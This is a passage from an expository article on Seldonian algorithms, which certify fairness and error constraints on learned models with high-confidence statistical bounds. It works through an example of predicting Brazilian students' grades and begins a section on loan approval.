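# Certifying constraints on a learned model's behaviour with high-confidence bounds

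## What a high-confidence bound on behaviour says

A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer has fitted to data by adjusting numbers called parameters. Such a model can predict grades, decide on loans, set insulin doses or write text. The people who use it often want it to stay within a limit, such as an error rate of at most 2%, or equal treatment of men and women up to some small difference. They can rarely check this by reading the parameters, because there are too many of them and because the answer also depends on the cases the model will be given. But they can test the model on a sample of cases and reason from the sample to the rest.

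Certifying a constraint means using data to show that a model's behaviour stays within a limit, with a stated probability of error. The user sets the limit and the largest acceptable chance of a wrong certificate. A statistical procedure then takes the data and returns either a model with a certificate that the limit holds, or no model at all. The statistics are old. Student published the t distribution in 1908, Clopper and Pearson their exact interval for proportions in 1934, and Hoeffding his inequality in 1963. Learning algorithms built around them are more recent. The best-known framework for building them is called Seldonian, a name given by Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (*Science*, 2019). The whole framework relies on an upper bound on an average.

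### Ten errors in a thousand tests

Suppose a team trains a classifier, tests it on 1,000 new cases and counts 10 errors, an observed error rate of 1%. The team wants to know the true error rate, which is the share of cases the model would get wrong across the whole population it will face.

The observed rate is an unbiased estimator of the true one, which means it would equal the true rate on average over many repeated samples, but the rate in any single sample can be misleading. A model with a true error rate of 1.5% makes 10 errors or fewer in 1,000 tests about 12% of the time, so the team's result would not be very surprising from such a model. A model with a true rate of 2% does so about 1% of the time, so that rate is much less plausible.

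To turn this into a decision, write θ for the model and define a constraint function g(θ), a number that measures undesirable behaviour in expectation. The sign convention is that g(θ) ≤ 0 means the model is acceptable. If the team wants at most 2% errors, then

g(θ) = (true error rate of θ) − 0.02.

Nobody knows g(θ). The team can compute a high-confidence upper bound U from its tests, a number with the property that

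Pr(U ≥ g(θ)) ≥ 1 − δ,

where δ is the error probability the team accepts, say 0.05. If U comes out at or below zero, the team accepts the model. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019), in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*, stress a point about this formula that is easy to read past: the random quantity in it is the bound. The true mean is a fixed number. A new sample of 1,000 cases would give a new U, and δ limits how often such a U lands too low.

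### Three upper bounds

Subtracting 0.02 from an upper bound on the error rate gives U, so we only need to bound that rate. Let X₁, …, Xₙ be the test results, with 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and let X̄ be their average. The three bounds below assume that the results are independent draws from the population of interest and that the team fixed the model before looking at them.

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average can fall below the true mean μ. If every observation lies between a and b, then for any distance s

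Pr(μ − X̄ ≥ s) ≤ exp(−2ns² / (b − a)²).

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for s gives the upper bound

X̄ + (b − a) · √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

For the team's data this is 0.01 + √(ln 20 / 2000), or about 4.9%. The only extra assumption is that results lie in a known range from a to b, which is always true of yes/no results. The bound is wide because the formula ignores the observed scatter and must hold for every distribution on the range. That includes one that is 0 half the time and 1 half the time, where results scatter five times as much as they do at an error rate of 1%.

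Student's t bound does use the scatter. With σ̂ for the sample standard deviation and t₁₋δ,ₙ₋₁ for the relevant percentile of the t distribution, it is

X̄ + (σ̂ / √n) · t₁₋δ,ₙ₋₁.

Here σ̂ is about 0.0995 and the percentile about 1.646, so the bound is roughly 1.5%. Its validity depends on the sample mean having a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, as Phan, Thomas and Learned-Miller (2021) point out in *Towards Practical Mean Bounds for Small Samples*. For a finite sample, this is strictly true only if the individual observations are normal. By the central limit theorem, the mean's distribution gets closer to normal as n grows, and a common rule of thumb is that 30 observations are enough. Phan and colleagues give an example with log-normal data in which the mean's distribution is still visibly skewed at 80 observations.

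For yes/no results, the Clopper-Pearson bound uses the exact binomial distribution. Suppose a model makes 10 errors in 1,000 tests. For each possible error rate p, we can compute the chance of seeing 10 or fewer errors. This chance falls as p rises, from about 12% at p = 1.5% to 5% at p = 1.69% and 1% at p = 2%. The bound is the largest p at which the chance is still at least δ, which is about 1.7% for δ = 5%. The bound fails with probability at most δ, because it falls below the true rate only when the error count is so low that, at the true rate, a count that low or lower has a probability under δ.

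| Bound | Assumption beyond independent tests | 10 errors in 1,000 | 0 errors in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | known range | 4.9% | 12.2% |
| Student's t | sample mean is normal | 1.5% | 0% |
| Clopper–Pearson | results are yes/no | 1.7% | 3.0% |

With a limit of 2%, the team would accept the model under the t and Clopper–Pearson bounds but reject it under Hoeffding's, given the same ten errors. To certify 2% with Hoeffding's bound at an observed error rate of 1%, the team would need about 15,000 tests.

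The exact bound is usually the right choice for error rates. But many constraints concern quantities that are not yes/no, such as a prediction error in grade points or a harm score between 0 and 1. For these, practitioners have long had to choose between a valid bound that is too wide and a tight one that is only approximately valid. Learned-Miller and Thomas proposed a bound for any variable on a known interval that is about as tight as Student's t in their simulations, but they could prove it valid only for yes/no variables and a closely related class. Phan and colleagues later proved validity for a related family of bounds. One bound in that family is never looser than Hoeffding's at the values of δ used in practice, and it reduces to Clopper–Pearson for yes/no data.

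The assumption that tests are independent usually gets too little scrutiny. Ten questions about each of 100 text passages are not 1,000 independent tests, since a model that misreads a passage will tend to get several of the questions about it wrong. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated such clustered tests and found that confidence intervals based on a normal approximation did not achieve their stated confidence level on small samples, even after the standard correction for clustering.

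### How the t bound fails

The last column of the table shows the worst case. Suppose a model's true failure probability is 1% and a team runs 100 tests. The chance of seeing no failures is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. When that happens, the sample mean and sample standard deviation are both zero, so the t bound is also zero. The team asked for an error probability of 5%, but in about 37% of samples it gets a bound of 0% on a true failure rate of 1%.

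A valid upper bound on the failure rate cannot be arbitrarily low just because a sample contains no failures. Suppose that, under some true failure rate, a sample has zero failures with probability above δ. A bound with confidence 1 − δ must then be at least that rate whenever the sample has no failures, because otherwise it would be too low with probability above δ. Learned-Miller and Thomas give the example of four tosses of a fair coin, scored 0 or 1. All four come up 0 with probability 6.25%, which is more than 5%, so after four zeros any valid 95% upper bound on the mean must be at least one half.

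Their simulations show that the trouble also arises in samples that contain failures. For each combination of distribution, sample size and confidence level, they drew 10,000 samples and counted how often the bound covered the true mean. Hoeffding's bound covered it far more often than requested. The t bound often fell short on yes/no data and on right-skewed data, where most values are small and a few are large. A user who asked for 80% confidence might get 60%. On left-skewed data, the t bound was wider than necessary. Data on rare harms are right-skewed, with many harmless cases and an occasional bad one, so the t bound is over-optimistic when a safety team would want to rely on it.

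Tests of language models have the same problem. Bowyer and colleagues drew true accuracies at random between 0 and 1 and simulated 80,000 test sets in all, with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each. With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals based on the central limit theorem contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. That figure is an average over all accuracies, most of which are well away from 0 and 1, and coverage can be much lower near those extremes. At a true failure rate of 1% and 100 tests, the one-sided t bound covers the true rate 63% of the time.

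The same paper recommends against Clopper–Pearson for everyday reporting because it tends to be too wide, and prefers approximate or Bayesian intervals whose coverage is closer to the nominal level. That is sensible advice for error bars on a leaderboard. But the user of a certificate needs the error probability to stay below δ at the model's true rate, and good average coverage over many rates does not guarantee that.

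The t bound becomes more reliable with more data. With 1,000 tests and a true failure rate of 1%, it falls below the true rate in about 6.6% of samples, close to the 5% requested. Its accuracy depends more on the expected number of failures in the sample than on the number of tests, so the rule of 30 observations is a poor guide for rare events.

### From one test to a learning algorithm

So far we have assumed that the model is given. A learning algorithm has to find one, and if it tries thousands of models, some will look safe on the data by luck. Thomas and colleagues addressed this by attaching the guarantee to the algorithm instead of the model.

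They first published the idea in a preprint. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, posed what they call a Seldonian optimisation problem, and the 2019 article in *Science* kept the statement and added a classification algorithm to the earlier examples. Let D be the data, a an algorithm, and a(D) the model that a returns when it runs on D. The designer looks for

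the algorithm a that maximises f(a), subject to Pr(gᵢ(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δᵢ for every i = 1, …, n.

Here f measures how useful an algorithm is, for instance by the accuracy of the models it tends to produce, and each pair (gᵢ, δᵢ) is one constraint with its own error probability. Ordinary machine learning searches over models θ for the one with the highest score. In the Seldonian problem, the designer searches over algorithms instead, before any user is involved. The name comes from Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. Asimov's laws of robotics are absolute, and according to the 2019 supplement, they fail because they leave no room for probability.

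The bound is probabilistic because, according to the 2017 preprint, nobody can guarantee in general that undesirable behaviour will never occur. *AI Safety*, the group's website at the University of Massachusetts, adds that an algorithm that needed certainty could never act, since no finite sample rules out every harm.

The algorithm's designer decides which kinds of constraint function it can handle and builds an interface for them, and the user picks gᵢ and δᵢ. The user doesn't need to know gᵢ(θ) for any model. They can supply an unbiased estimator, such as "1 if this prediction was wrong, 0 otherwise, minus 0.02", or type a formula using ready-made quantities such as error rates for each group. Thomas and colleagues argue that the burden should fall on the designer in this way because people who apply machine learning in medicine or lending are often not statisticians. Their article also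 makes clear that the framework doesn't protect against harms the user didn't think to specify.

Finding the best algorithm in this sense is generally intractable, so an algorithm is called Seldonian if it satisfies all the probability constraints and only tries to do well on f. A quasi-Seldonian algorithm satisfies the constraints only approximately, because it relies on a bound such as Student's t. The group's UMass tutorial builds a quasi-Seldonian algorithm because such algorithms are more practical and need less data. Thomas and colleagues defend the practice by noting that medical research uses t-tests all the time, and they ask designers to state their assumptions openly. They also reject calling an algorithm Seldonian "for normally distributed data" when real data will not be normal. Their defence is reasonable when undesirable outcomes are common enough to appear several times in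 the sample, but it fails for rare ones, as the 37% above shows.

### Several constraints, and many candidates

The problem statement gives each constraint its own δᵢ. A user who wants all the constraints to hold at once needs the union bound, by which the probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. With two constraints, testing each at δ = 0.025 keeps the probability of any error within 5%.

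Splitting δ between two constraints loosens each bound only slightly. For 10 errors in 1,000 tests, the Clopper–Pearson bound rises from 1.7% at δ = 0.05 to 1.8% at δ = 0.025. If ten constraints share the 5% equally, each gets 0.005, the bound rises to 2.1%, and the model no longer passes a limit of 2%. Some bounds also split δ in their own derivation. Maurer and Pontil (2009) derived one for bounded variables, using half of δ to bound the variance and the other half to bound the mean. For the running example it gives 2.7%, between the Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson bounds.

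An algorithm that picks its model and tests it on the same data can be more likely to return an unsafe model than the error rate of a single test suggests. If 20 candidate models are all slightly over the limit and each has a 5% chance of passing its test by luck, then by the union bound the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 20 × 5%, or 100%. If the tests are independent, it is 64%. Thomas and colleagues considered a rule that allows every model the data seem to support with confidence 1 − δ, but rejected it because the probability of returning an unsafe model could reach δ times the number of models in the search, up to certainty. Their algorithms instead choose a single candidate on one part of the data and test it on another part. The test then covers only one model, which was chosen without using the test data.

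### What δ refers to

In the constraint Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, only the data D are random, and D includes any random numbers the algorithm uses. Once the algorithm has returned a model, that model either meets the limit g(a(D)) ≤ 0 or does not. As Thomas and colleagues explain, δ is therefore a rate over repeated data sets. If many teams each collected a complete data set from the same source and ran the same algorithm, at most about a fraction δ of them would get a model that exceeds the limit.

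The confidence level 1 − δ is not the probability that a particular certified model is safe, and the two can differ greatly. Suppose 1,000 teams each test one candidate on 1,000 cases, with a limit of 2%, δ = 0.05 and the Clopper–Pearson bound. A candidate passes if it makes 12 errors or fewer. If all the candidates have a true error rate just above 2%, about 38 teams will receive a certificate, and all of those certificates will be wrong. The procedure still meets its guarantee, since 38 in 1,000 is less than 5%. If all the candidates instead have a true error rate of 1%, about 790 teams will receive a certificate, and all of those certificates will be right. A team with a certificate cannot tell from δ which of these situations it is in.

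A Bayesian analysis would answer the team's question directly, with the probability that this model is within the limit given these data. It needs a prior, which is an assumption made before testing about how good the candidates are, and the answer is only as sound as that assumption. Bowyer and colleagues note that people often read confidence intervals as if they were Bayesian ones. The frequency guarantee needs no prior, but it is a statement about the procedure, not about this model in particular.

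δ can also be confused with a failure rate that the user tolerates inside g. Thomas and colleagues give the example of a neural network that classifies tumours. The user might define g so that g(θ) ≤ 0 exactly when the probability of calling a malignant tumour benign is at most 0.1%. If δ = 0.05, the 0.1% is a rate across patients for one fixed model, while the 5% is a rate across the data sets from which the algorithm might have learned. A demand such as "the probability of harm must be at most 5%" is therefore ambiguous until someone specifies which rate is meant.

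Lowering δ takes less extra data than narrowing the bound. In Hoeffding's bound, δ appears only inside a logarithm, so cutting it from 5% to 0.1% takes about 2.3 times as much data for the same width. Halving the width at the same δ takes four times as much. Certifying a tolerated rate as small as 0.1% takes a lot of data even with the exact bound, because most samples of ordinary size contain no failures.

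The value of δ also doesn't restrict how far a model can exceed the limit when the guarantee fails. Conformal risk control, another family of methods, bounds an average over data sets instead. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two kinds of guarantee and concludes that neither strictly dominates the other. An average error rate of at most 2% would allow half of all data sets to yield a model with no errors and the other half a model with a 4% error rate. A Seldonian constraint with the same 2% limit and δ = 0.05 would forbid this, but it would allow models with a 50% error rate if they came from fewer than one data set in twenty.

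### Penalties and chance constraints

The usual way to discourage bad behaviour in machine learning is to add a penalty to the objective, so that the algorithm minimises its prediction error plus λ times the undesirable quantity. But λ is hard to choose. Thomas and colleagues invented a simple hiring problem in which a linear model predicts applicants' aptitude from a résumé score, on a scale from −3 to 3. Plain least-squares regression overrated one group relative to the other by 0.67 on average, and λ had to be about 4.9 to bring the average gap below 0.1. They could find that value only by simulating 1,000 training sets from a distribution they had made up, which a real user cannot do. A personnel manager could judge a limit of 0.1 on the gap, because it is in units of aptitude, but would have no way to judge a λ of 4.9.

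Even with a well-chosen λ, a model can by chance show no gap on a small data set and have a large one in the population. Penalizing the observed gap does not correct for this. One of the group's algorithms combines a penalty with a certificate. It uses the penalty to guide the search for a candidate model, then returns the candidate only if it passes the test on fresh data.

Chance-constrained programming, which Charnes and Cooper began in the 1950s, looks like the Seldonian problem but differs in two ways. It seeks the best θ subject to Pr(g(θ, W) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, where W stands for the circumstances the solution will meet, such as a robot's surroundings. The probability is over circumstances for a fixed θ, so its δ is similar to the 0.1% in the tumour example. Most methods also assume that the user knows the distribution of W. Some need only a set of possible distributions or the ability to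 draw samples, but according to Thomas and colleagues these tend to require convex problems or particular families of distributions, and none that they knew of could handle their hiring example. In the Seldonian setting, the distribution is unknown and the user has only data.

### No Solution Found

When the bound is above zero, a Seldonian algorithm returns No Solution Found (NSF) instead of a model. The designer adds NSF to the set of possible outputs and sets g(NSF) ≤ 0, so that returning it never counts as a violation. The constraints may be impossible to satisfy together, as with certain pairs of fairness definitions, or there may be too little data for the δ the user chose. You can't tell which from the output, and it is not evidence that the candidate was bad. In the example with 1,000 teams and a true error rate of 1%, about 210 teams get NSF for an acceptable model.

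Returning NSF is harmless when the algorithm's task is to improve on an existing system. A clinic can keep its current dosing rule, and a lender can keep its current scorecard. Thomas and colleagues concede that the formulation may not be viable in applications where someone must make a new decision and has nothing to fall back on. The existing system may have faults, but g(NSF) ≤ 0 holds by definition regardless of them.

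Under this convention, an algorithm that always returns NSF satisfies every constraint and is therefore Seldonian, as the 2019 supplement acknowledges. An algorithm can end up doing this by accident. With 1,000 tests and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's bound on an error rate is 3.9% even when the model makes no errors. An algorithm that uses this bound to enforce a 2% limit on that much data will return NSF for every model, so its guarantee holds but it is useless. The objective f is meant to penalise such algorithms, but the probability constraint does not. A low violation rate is therefore weak evidence for an algorithm unless one also knows how often it returned a model. In their classification experiments, Thomas and colleagues plot both frequencies against the amount of training data.

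## Predicting student grades with a constraint tested on held-out data

The first full example in the *Science* article is about predicting how well applicants will do at university. Thomas and colleagues had records of 43,303 students, with each student's gender, scores on nine entrance exams, and average grade over the first three semesters on a scale from 0 (F) to 4 (A). The students were Brazilian, and according to the 2017 preprint, the data came from an evaluation of the country's quota system. A university could use such predictions to filter applications, as UMass points out.

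On average, ordinary least-squares regression on the exam scores overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's. The two average errors differed by 0.28 grade points. A neural network and a random forest did about the same, with gaps of 0.27.

### The constraint

Call the predicted grade minus the actual grade the prediction error, and let d(θ) be the mean error for women minus the mean error for men. The user wants this gap to be at most ε in either direction, so the constraint function is

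g(θ) = |d(θ)| − ε.

In the grade study, ε and δ are both 0.05, but ε is in grade points and δ is a probability.

The constraint doesn't require equal predictions for men and women. Rearranging the averages gives

d(θ) = (gap in mean predictions) − (gap in mean grades),

so a model passes if the gap in its predictions matches the gap in real grades to within 0.05. The model doesn't see an applicant's gender. It can only change d(θ) through the weights it puts on the nine exams, for instance by relying more on exams where women did relatively well.

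### Pairing students

The bounds in the previous section apply to the mean of independent observations, while g(θ) contains two means and an absolute value. To get a single mean, the algorithm pairs one woman with one man and subtracts:

Zᵢ = (error for woman i) − (error for man i).

If a model predicts 3.1 for a woman who gets 3.4, and 3.0 for a man who gets 2.8, the errors are −0.3 and 0.2, and their difference, Z, is −0.5. One pair gives very little information about the model, but Z is an unbiased estimator of d(θ), and pairs with no students in common are independent. If one group is larger, its leftover students go unused.

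To bound |d(θ)|, the algorithm computes one upper bound on d(θ) and another on −d(θ), takes the larger, and subtracts ε to get U. Each bound uses error probability δ/2, so by the union bound both hold with probability at least 1 − δ. Averaging |Zᵢ| would not give |d(θ)|, because even a model with no gap has many pairs in which one student's error is much larger than the other's.

### The algorithm

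Thomas and colleagues call their algorithm non-discriminatory linear regression, or NDLR. It has four steps.

1. Put 20% of the data in a set D₁ and the other 80% in a set D₂.
2. Candidate selection: using only D₁, search for the linear model with the lowest mean squared error among those that look likely to pass the test in step 3.
3. Safety test: compute U for this one model from the pairs in D₂.
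4. Return the model if U ≤ 0, and No Solution Found (NSF) otherwise.

NDLR uses Hoeffding's bound. A second version, QNDLR, uses Student's t and is therefore quasi-Seldonian. A third, QNDLR(λ), adds a penalty of λ times the observed gap to the objective in step 2, to move the search toward models with a gap well under the limit.

In step 2, NDLR searches for a model that minimises a score. If a model is predicted to pass the test, its score is its mean squared error. Otherwise, its score is a constant larger than any possible mean squared error, plus the amount by which its predicted bound exceeds ε. A search that starts among models predicted to fail can therefore follow the score down towards those predicted to pass.

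The 20/80 split suits a linear model, which has few enough weights to fit on about 8,700 students. Larger models need more data for fitting. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the same design to train neural networks that turn each person's record into a list of numbers, from which others can build classifiers. The constraint limits how differently any such classifier can treat two groups. Candidate selection used 90% of the training data, and the test used the other 10%.

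### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose the algorithm returns a model θ that violates the constraint. Because the algorithm returned it, U ≤ 0. Because the model is bad, g(θ) > 0. Together these give

U ≤ 0 < g(θ),

so the upper bound came out below the quantity it was supposed to bound. For a model chosen without looking at the test data, a valid bound does this with probability at most δ.

The candidate θ_c is such a model. It depends on D₁, and D₁ is independent of D₂. Whatever D₁ turns out to be, the candidate is fixed before the test begins, and the chance that U falls below g(θ_c) is at most δ. Averaging over all possible D₁ gives

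Pr(g(a(D)) > 0) ≤ E[ Pr(U < g(θ_c) | D₁) ] ≤ δ.

NSF adds nothing to the left-hand side, because g(NSF) ≤ 0 by definition.

The proof doesn't depend on how step 2 works. UMass Amherst's *A Simple Seldonian Algorithm* likewise allows any method of choosing the candidate that doesn't use the safety data. A poor search will produce more NSFs or less accurate models, but it can't raise the error probability above δ.

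The proof also shows that δ/2 is stricter than necessary. A fixed model can't have a gap both above ε and below −ε. If it violates the constraint, it can pass only if the bound on the violated side fails, which has probability at most δ/2. Testing each side at the full δ would therefore be valid. Regulators routinely do this when they test whether two drugs are equivalent, using two one-sided tests at 5% each.

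### What fails without the split

Splitting is expensive, since four-fifths of the students contribute nothing to the fit. Suppose the algorithm instead used all the data for both jobs, computing U for every model in the search and returning the most accurate one with U ≤ 0. As in the earlier example with 20 candidates, any of the bad models might then pass by luck. With |Θ| models in the search, the union bound limits the probability of returning one only to

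min(1, δ|Θ|).

Since there are infinitely many linear models, the limit here is 1.

This is a worst case. Two models with nearly the same weights will usually pass or fail together, and if every model in the search had exactly the same sampling error, reusing the data would do no harm. The harm depends on how much freedom the search has to find models that fit noise in the sample. It is probably small for nine weights and 43,303 students, and can be large for a neural network. The direction of the bias is still predictable, because selection favours estimates that understate the true risk, as Prinster and colleagues put it.

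Luo and colleagues tuned several earlier fairness methods to meet the limit on a validation set. Four could, but their models often broke the limit on new test data. The validation set was separate from the training data, but it stopped being a fair test once the researchers used it to choose settings.

### Why the search uses a wider bound

Candidate selection predicts whether a model will pass the test by computing the same kind of bound from D₁, adjusted to the size of D₂. The simplest version would use the test's formula, but the algorithm would then return No Solution Found (NSF) too often.

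Accuracy and the constraint conflict in this problem, so the most accurate model the search allows tends to have a predicted bound right at the limit. Even if D₁ gave the correct gap and scatter for this model, it would pass the test only about half the time, because the gap in D₂ is about as likely to be above the true gap as below it. In practice its chance is lower, because the search favours models whose gap looks small in D₁ by luck.

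UMass Amherst and QNDLR both deal with this by doubling the margin that the search adds to the observed gap, a fix that UMass Amherst calls a hack. Luo and colleagues also inflate the bound during the search, but by a factor they tune.

QNDLR doubles the margin in its search, but the result is only about 1.4 times the test's margin when the groups are equal in size. The search formula divides by the square root of the number of students in D₂, while the test divides by the square root of the number of pairs, which is at most half the number of students. In the 2017 version of NDLR, the search widened Hoeffding's margin by a factor of √2, which only makes up for the pairing and leaves no extra margin for chance. These choices affect how often the user gets a model, but not the guarantee.

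### How much data each bound needs

Hoeffding's bound needs a known range. Grades lie between 0 and 4, and we can clip predictions to the same scale, so each error lies between −4 and 4. The difference between two errors then lies between −8 and 8, which is a range of 16. With δ/2 = 0.025, the bound adds

16 · √(ln 40 / (2n))

to the observed gap, where n is the number of pairs. For this to be at most 0.05, n must be about 189,000, even if the observed gap is exactly zero. The test set has about 34,600 students and so at most about 17,300 pairs. With that many, the margin is 0.165, more than three times the limit, and NDLR would return NSF for every model.

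Testing each side at the full δ lowers the requirement to about 153,000 pairs. Also applying Hoeffding's inequality to students individually, so that each error has a range of 8, halves that to about 77,000 students of each gender. This is still more than four times as many as the data contain.

Student's t uses the observed scatter instead of the range. Suppose prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.8 grade points in each group, which is plausible for grades on this scale. The paired differences then have a standard deviation of about 1.13, whereas Hoeffding's bound has to allow for a standard deviation of 8. The table compares the two bounds under this assumption, along with the Maurer–Pontil bound from the previous section, which uses the observed scatter but doesn't assume normality.

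| Bound | Pairs needed if the observed gap is zero | Margin with 17,300 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | 189,000 | 0.165 |
| Maurer–Pontil | 10,000 | 0.035 |
| Student's t | 2,000 | 0.017 |

QNDLR gets its smaller margin by assuming that the mean of the paired differences is normally distributed. This assumption is milder here than it is for rare harms, because the mean is taken over thousands of pairs and changing any one pair moves it by less than 0.001.

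The table also suggests that Thomas and colleagues didn't have to choose between NSF and an approximate guarantee. If the scatter is as assumed, a fully Seldonian algorithm using the Maurer–Pontil bound could certify a model with an observed gap of up to about 0.015. They mention this bound as a possible improvement to their classification algorithm but did not use it in these experiments.

Both versions assume that the test data come from the population the model will be used on, and this assumption matters more in practice. The records contain grades, so they cover only people who enrolled. A university that used the model to filter applicants would apply it to a wider group than the one it was tested on.

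### Results for grades

Thomas and colleagues first compared the algorithms on their invented hiring problem, where they knew the true gap of every model. With ε = 0.1, NDLR needed around 300,000 applicants to return a model more than half the time, and QNDLR needed around 10,000. Hoeffding's formula gives a similar figure for NDLR. If aptitudes and predictions both run from −3 to 3, the paired differences have a range of 24, and the test needs about 106,000 pairs, or 266,000 applicants in all. The 2017 preprint reported 500,000 for NDLR and 1,500 for QNDLR, so the experimental figures are only rough guides. In 200 trials at each size, NDLR never returned a model over the limit, and QNDLR did so at a rate below δ.

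They ran only the t versions on the real grades. For each of the 43,303 students, they trained on all the others and predicted that student's grade (leave-one-out cross-validation). The gaps below are women's mean error minus men's.

| Method | Gap in grade points |
|---|---|
| Least squares | −0.28 |
| Neural network | −0.27 |
| Random forest | −0.27 |
| Penalty only, λ = 0.1 | −0.26 |
| Penalty only, λ = 1 | −0.04 |
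| QNDLR | 0.03 |
| QNDLR(0.1) | 0.03 |
| QNDLR(1.0) | 0.01 |

The penalty method with λ = 1 also kept the gap under 0.05, but Thomas and colleagues conclude from the error bars that it would exceed the limit more than 5% of the time. With λ = 0.1, the penalty had almost no effect by itself, while QNDLR(0.1), whose models must also pass the test, kept the gap to 0.03.

The constrained models had a slightly higher mean squared error than the ordinary ones. The paper warns against reading its results as better predictions for everyone. The constraint also covers only the difference between the groups, so a model that overrated all students by half a grade would satisfy it.

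All three versions of QNDLR returned a model in all 43,303 runs. Any two runs shared all but two of their students, so the runs are close to being one run repeated. They show that the algorithm can find a useful model on this data set, but not how often it would return a bad one across independent data sets, which is what δ limits. The evidence for that limit is the proof, the hiring simulation and the classification study.

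### Five definitions of fairness

For the classification study, Thomas and colleagues changed the task to predicting whether a student's average grade would be at least 3.0. A positive prediction means a predicted average of 3.0 or more. They ran the experiment once for each of five fairness definitions from the research literature, with δ = 0.05.

| Definition | Constraint on men and women |
|---|---|
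| Disparate impact | the lower rate of positive predictions is at least 80% of the higher |
| Demographic parity | rates of positive predictions differ by at most 0.15 |
| Equal opportunity | false negative rates differ by at most 0.2 |
| Equalized odds | differences in false negative and false positive rates add up to at most 0.35 |
| Predictive equality | false positive rates differ by at most 0.2 |

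Users write these constraints as formulas, and the algorithm bounds each rate separately, then combines the bounds. The rest of the design is the same as for regression, with a Hoeffding version and a t version.

The comparison included standard classifiers with no fairness constraint and two methods built for fairness. Fairlearn enforces constraints that are linear in quantities such as group error rates. Fairness Constraints limits the covariance between gender and the model's output, which it uses as a proxy for disparate impact. There were 250 trials for each amount of training data. Each trial used a training set drawn at random from the student records, and measured accuracy and unfairness on a larger set drawn from the remaining students.

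Both Seldonian versions broke the constraints in fewer than 5% of trials, for every definition and every amount of data. The standard classifiers usually broke them at every training-set size. Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints did well in some settings but failed in others, and with small training sets they often returned unfair models even under the definitions they were designed for. They always returned a model, whereas the Seldonian algorithms often returned "No Solution Found" (NSF) when data were scarce. With enough data, the Seldonian algorithms consistently returned models about as accurate as the best alternatives.

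Some of these comparisons put the other methods at a disadvantage to the Seldonian ones. Fairness Constraints was designed only to limit disparate impact. The version of Fairlearn available at the time supported two of the five definitions, so it enforced equalized odds as a stand-in for the other three. The failures on small training sets under the definitions each method was built to enforce are better evidence, because they result from the lack of a test on new data.

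The developers of the Seldonian Toolkit, a software library for these algorithms, later repeated the study with a newer release of Fairlearn that supports more of the definitions. Seldonian ML's *Tutorial E* reports that the new Fairlearn models reached near-optimal accuracy with almost any amount of data, which the old ones never did. The new models still broke the constraints, and for disparate impact they broke them with high probability at most sample sizes. The quasi-Seldonian algorithm needed the most data to return a model, but it was the only method that met the constraints at every size. The rerun covered only the t version, and its limit for demographic parity was 0.2 instead of 0.15.

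The number of trials limits what such experiments can show about δ. With 250 trials and no violations, the Clopper–Pearson bound on the violation rate is 1.2%, which is below 5%. The rerun had 50 trials per size, so even with no violations the bound is 5.8%. Luo and colleagues trained each method 20 times per setting and aimed for a violation rate of at most 10%. They report that their method met this target and returned a model at least 90% of the time. But 20 trials without a violation are consistent with a true rate of nearly 14%. Their guarantee depends mainly on the proof and its assumptions, which they list: independent data, a normal distribution for the mean, and an adversary that finds the worst possible classifier. They only approximate this adversary, using a trained network.

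### When the answer is No Solution Found

Some constraints cannot be satisfied together. Suppose a user wants two groups' mean predictions to differ by at most 0.1, and their mean prediction errors to differ by at most 0.1 as well. The difference in mean errors is the difference in mean predictions minus the difference in mean outcomes, so both constraints can hold only if the mean outcomes differ by at most 0.2. In the invented hiring problem, the groups' mean aptitudes differ by 2, so no model can meet both constraints.

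A Seldonian algorithm can handle two contradictory constraints without detecting the contradiction. Every candidate breaks at least one of them, and passes the test for that constraint with probability at most δ. The algorithm therefore returns No Solution Found (NSF) with probability at least 1 − δ. Thomas and colleagues count this as an advantage over methods with a single built-in definition of fairness, whose users couldn't have requested both constraints.

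The more common complaint is that a user with little data may get no model even when the constraint can be satisfied. Under the scatter assumed above, QNDLR's test with 17,300 pairs rejects a model whose true gap is 0.02, well inside the limit of 0.05, about 6% of the time. With a quarter as many pairs, it rejects the same model nearly 60% of the time.

Thomas and colleagues argue that a lack of data does not justify dropping the constraint and going back to ordinary regression, which offers no guarantee. They suggest weaker guarantees instead. One such guarantee would require only that nobody could prove negligence by using the same data to show with high confidence that the model's gap exceeds ε.

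Such a rule reverses the burden of proof and is easiest to satisfy when there is little data. With 100 pairs, the margin of the t bound is about 0.22, so a model with an observed gap of 0.27, roughly what ordinary regression had on the student data, would pass. The authors say that these weaker variants don't give satisfying guarantees, and they prefer quasi-Seldonian algorithms as a compromise.

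Their reply is convincing when the user can wait for more data or has something to fall back on. *SNPL* (2025), a paper on improving decision policies while protecting several outcomes, includes a fallback in its data-splitting baseline, which returns to the existing policy if any protected outcome fails its test. The paper's own method instead learns and evaluates the policy simultaneously. Prinster and colleagues avoid an all-or-nothing choice by starting from a policy already known to be safe and mixing in as much of the new one as the data support, so a shortage of data leads to a smaller change.

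A university that has never used a prediction model has no such starting point, though it does have an admissions process. After an NSF, it should not try another candidate on the same test data, which Luo and colleagues explicitly rule out.

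## Approving loans under constraints written as formulas

In the grade study, the designers turned the constraint into a mean of paired differences by hand. A bank that wants women's approval rate to be at least 80% of men's would need a new derivation, and so would a bank that wants equal error rates. The classification study avoided this by letting users write constraints as formulas. *Offline Contextual Bandits with High Probability Fairness Guarantees* (Metevier, Giguere and colleagues, 2019) explains how this works and uses it in an algorithm called RobinHood, which derives a bound for the constraint the user types.

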